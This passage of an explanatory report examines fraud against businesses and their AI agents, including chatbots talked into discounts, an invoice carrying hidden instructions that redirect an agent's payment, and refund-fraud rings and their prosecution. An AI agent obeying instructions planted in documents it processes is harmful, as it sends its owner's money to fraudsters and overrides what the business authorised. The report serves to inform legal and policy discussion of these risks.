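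The British customer who reportedly talked a chatbot into an 80 per cent discount would probably have had a weak claim to it. The customer haggled for an hour, which is not dishonest in itself. But according to the post that Hinojosa discusses, the shop's checkout rejected the chatbot's discount code, a strong hint that the offer was not genuine. The customer then paid a deposit and put the code in the order's comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit, so if the post is accurate, the shop lost time rather than thousands of pounds.

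The customer in the Canadian car buy-back case, who had apparently misled nobody, did better. OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that after press attention the dealer honoured the offer, which matched the balance of the customer's car loan. Bad publicity can therefore make a business pay without a court deciding whether it must.

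### Losses that nobody agreed to take

If a thief tricks a business's agent into sending money, the business may try to get it back from its bank. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, gives the example of a tiny firm whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them.

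British rules offer two ways to recover such a payment, but neither clearly applies. A bank must promptly refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. This firm had authorised its agent to pay invoices, though it could argue that it never agreed to payments based on a fraudster's instructions. Since October 2024, a separate scheme has reimbursed consumers, charities and very small firms when a fraudster deceives them into making a payment. Its definition refers to deceiving "a consumer", so it is unclear whether the scheme applies when the fraudster deceives software instead.

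Some of the harm falls on people outside the transaction. 404 Media's *How a 'Refund Fraud' Gang Stole $700,000 From Amazon* points out that a false claim of non-delivery can count against the driver who delivered the parcel. An agent that accepts thousands of such claims could therefore damage drivers' work records as well as the shop's profits.

### When tricking an agent is a crime

American prosecutors have charged refund groups with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which means using electronic communications across state or national borders in a scheme to get money by deception. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wyatt Douglas Miller* (2023), the indictment of the Artemis Refund Group, describes how investigators tested the service. In February 2023, an informant asked the group for help with a refund, then bought a $541.41 handbag. On 13 March the informant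 told the group the bag had arrived, and the refund came through the same day. The group asked for 15 per cent, about $81, in Bitcoin.

The indictment treats the retailer as the victim of the deception, so a similar charge could probably apply if an AI agent had handled the claim instead of an employee. Prosecutors have already brought fraud charges over the abuse of automated systems. The US Department of Justice's *Five Men Indicted in Nationwide Refund and Payment Processing “Glitch” Scheme* announces a 22-count indictment for wire fraud and money laundering against five men who allegedly exploited payment processors to generate millions of dollars in bogus refunds.

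Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person in England and Wales can commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a system that responds without human involvement. A customer who lies to a shop's AI agent therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that no person believed the lie.

Exploits that don't involve lying are harder to classify. The customer in the kitchen-appliance example got extra credits by asking again. If she told the agent that she had not received a credit, she lied to get money. If she only repeated her request, a prosecutor would have to argue that asking implied she was still owed something, or find another offence that fits.

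### Free coding help and unauthorised access

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing protected computers without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law merely by misusing access they are entitled to. A thief is not entitled to enter someone else's Instagram account, but anyone may talk to a restaurant's chatbot, so the law may not cover a person who misuses one.

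For that reason, the lawyers Gizmodo interviewed thought it highly unlikely that using Chipotle's chatbot for free coding help violated the Act. Joseph DeMarco, who specialises in cybercrime, saw no hacking or password-guessing in the project and compared it to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco.

Breaking a website's terms of use is a separate and usually civil matter. Chipotle's terms forbid users to modify its services except as needed for their intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, said that connecting Chipotle's chatbot to an outside coding tool had nothing to do with customer support. That could give Chipotle grounds to sue, but it might win little, because the chatbot was open to the public and the project barely affected the company's costs.

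Lev-Aritz saw more danger in the developer's invitation to use the same method on other companies. Publishing a template could help prove intent in a case under the Act, and each new target might also sue. The developer, Rob Dezendorf, told Gizmodo that the project was "definitely not legal". Chipotle had not sued him by early June 2026.

Liability under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on whether access was unauthorised and whether the person knew it, so a British case about a public chatbot would raise much the same question. In both Britain and the United States, a business would have a stronger case if it had withdrawn permission and the person had then got around a block.

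### What happened to the refund groups

The Artemis Refund Group operated on Telegram from April 2019. In October 2023, a grand jury in Oklahoma charged ten alleged members, aged 20 to 27, who faced up to 20 years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ten Members of International Cyber Fraud Ring Indicted for “Refund Fraud” Scheme*. Amazon's *Operation Chargeback*, named after the FBI investigation behind the case, gives a later total of 19 people charged, nine of them based outside the United States. Amazon lost more than $774,000 to the group through 249 customer accounts, or about $3,100 per account.

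KRMG's *11 individuals involved in refund fraud ring targeting online retailers receive sentences* reported that eleven defendants pleaded guilty and were sentenced. The same FBI investigation led to a case against another group, Noir's Luxury Refunds, whose Telegram channel once had more than 5,900 followers. The US Department of Justice's *Members of “Noir’s Luxury Refunds” Telegram Channel Sentenced to Prison* lists eight people and their sentences.

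| Group | Sentences | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis | 37 and 30 months for the two lead defendants | More than $774,000 from Amazon, and millions from retailers overall | Amazon |
| Noir's Luxury Refunds | 8 to 21 months for seven members; time served for an eighth, after 26 months in custody | The group claimed more than $1.2 million in refunds | US Department of Justice; Amazon |
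| Simple Refunds | Three years for the operator | More than $4 million in losses to retailers | Amazon |

These sentences are far below the 20-year maximum, but much harsher than many people in the trade expect. In the channels that Button and colleagues read, users predicted a fine, a warning or community service. One argued that there were too many refunders for the authorities to jail them all.

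The researchers found that the Artemis indictment caused "temporary panic" among vendors, but they did not measure how long it lasted or how many vendors quit. The number of new threads on both forums peaked in 2023, the year of the indictment. The drop after 2023 is weak evidence of deterrence, because the researchers collected the forum data before the end of 2024. Most of the Telegram posts they gathered also dated from 2024, so some discussion may have moved there.

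Retailers can also sue. Amazon's *Dismantling the fraud-as-a-service industry* describes five lawsuits from September 2025 that targeted individual users as well as operators. Amazon says all five groups either shut down or publicly promised to stop targeting the company. A group that keeps such a promise can still defraud other retailers. An earlier lawsuit had a more lasting effect because it revealed who ran the refund group REKK, which led to the Lithuanian arrest described above.

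### Closing a forum for a few months

Between 28 and 30 January 2025, police from several countries seized Nulled and Cracked, the two forums Button and colleagues had studied. The US Department of Justice's *Cracked and Nulled Marketplaces Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* says the forums' activities had affected at least 17 million Americans. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Cracked alone had more than four million users and that authorities also seized domains belonging to Sellix, Cracked's payment processor.

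Cracked's administrators kept posting on Telegram after the seizure. Hackread's *Operation Talent* said the forum might soon return under another domain, and Cracked was back online in April.

The seizure may still matter to people who used the forums. Police obtained email addresses, IP addresses and message histories for about ten million users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Dismantles Cracked and Nulled Cybercrime Hubs*. Investigators will have time to pursue only a small fraction of these leads. Authorities have seized other forums too, including LeakBase, which had more than 142,000 members, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Leads Dismantlement of One of the World's Largest Hacker Forums*.

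### How Telegram communities survive a ban

*Stayin' Alive*, a 2026 study by Marjanov, Tsuchiya and colleagues, followed 1,521 Telegram channels that supplied stolen data or led buyers to it. It excluded channels that mainly sold guides or services, so it would have left out most refund vendors. But refund vendors face the same problem of keeping their customers after a ban.

Some channel owners prepare for bans by running a gateway channel, which contains little except a link to the community's current home. Telegram is less likely to ban the gateway because it holds no stolen data. When Telegram bans the main channel, the owner opens a new one and changes the link. The study found 155 gateways, and more than 91 per cent of their links led to private channels that did not appear in ordinary searches.

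Channels with a gateway gained an average of 25 members a day, compared with nine for the others. The researchers may have discovered the channels with gateways earlier, when they were growing faster. A second calculation that allowed for this still showed them gaining ten members a day, compared with four for the others. Successful owners may also be more likely to set up gateways, so the gateways may not have caused all of the extra growth.

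Other owners prepare a backup channel in advance. In one case, Telegram banned a channel in June 2025, and its owner renamed the backup to replace it. Telegram banned the backup a month later, when it had just under 700 members, about 20 per cent of the original channel's peak. The researchers found no sign of a third channel.

A change in Telegram's own policy seems to have had a broader effect. The number of active stolen-data channels fell sharply after Telegram announced in September 2024 that it would give certain user data to law enforcement. Reports of more bans followed in January 2025.

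The study's survival results are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that gateways helped channels last longer and that the policy change had the opposite effect, but their results table gives both factors the same sign, which would mean that both affected survival in the same direction. The drop in the number of channels and the growth figures do not depend on this analysis.

Button and colleagues also found that links to refund communities go out of date quickly. They found more than 2,000 Telegram links on the two forums but could retrieve only 294 channels, and all of the roughly 500 Discord invitations had expired. Some links led to private channels or individual accounts, so these numbers do not measure how many communities the platforms had removed.

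### Why the threat of prison deters so few

The three groups in the table account for 20 known sentences, while Button and colleagues estimated that 60,000 to 90,000 people take part in organised refund fraud. Other courts have punished refund fraudsters too, but even if the true number of sentences were 200, only one participant in 300 to 450 would have been sentenced.

Suppose a client keeps $800 from a typical refund after paying the vendor, and would regard a conviction as equivalent to losing $50,000. If the chance of conviction were one in 300 per refund, the expected cost would be about $167. The fraud would stop looking worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 1.6 per cent. Longer sentences would raise the expected cost but have little effect on people who assume that nobody will prosecute them.

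Organisers face a greater risk, because they must advertise to strangers and any new client could be an informant. Even so, the cases take years. The Artemis leaders were sentenced in September 2025, more than six years after the scheme began. A teenager deciding today whether to request a refund may give little thought to such a distant punishment.

Many participants in the channels were young, and one told the others that the police did not care until he turned 18. Legal Newsline's *Alleged cybercrime leader charged with mail and wire fraud conspiracy* (2025) identifies the alleged leader of Noir's as Kareem Mustafa Ahmad, a 21-year-old from Alexandria, Egypt. If he ran the group from its start in July 2020, he was 16 or 17 when it began.

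The Noir's case also shows that a prosecution can require extensive international cooperation. American investigators were pursuing an alleged leader from Egypt and a member from Canada, with help from the Moroccan police. Britain seems to have done less, since Button and colleagues found no enforcement there against refund fraudsters apart from a few actions against corrupt couriers.

Finding a vendor's clients can be easier than finding the vendor. Artemis recorded its orders in a shared spreadsheet, and investigators matched one laptop order to an Amazon account, a home address in Oklahoma and a delivery record. The indictment refers to thousands of buyers, while the Justice Department's announcement refers to hundreds of customers who placed thousands of orders. Even hundreds of separate cases, each over a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, would overwhelm a prosecutor's office.

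Retailers can act against these clients more cheaply by closing their accounts or demanding repayment. These penalties are much milder than prison, but a retailer can impose them on thousands of people within weeks. The retailer is also more likely to punish an honest customer, because no court checks the evidence first.
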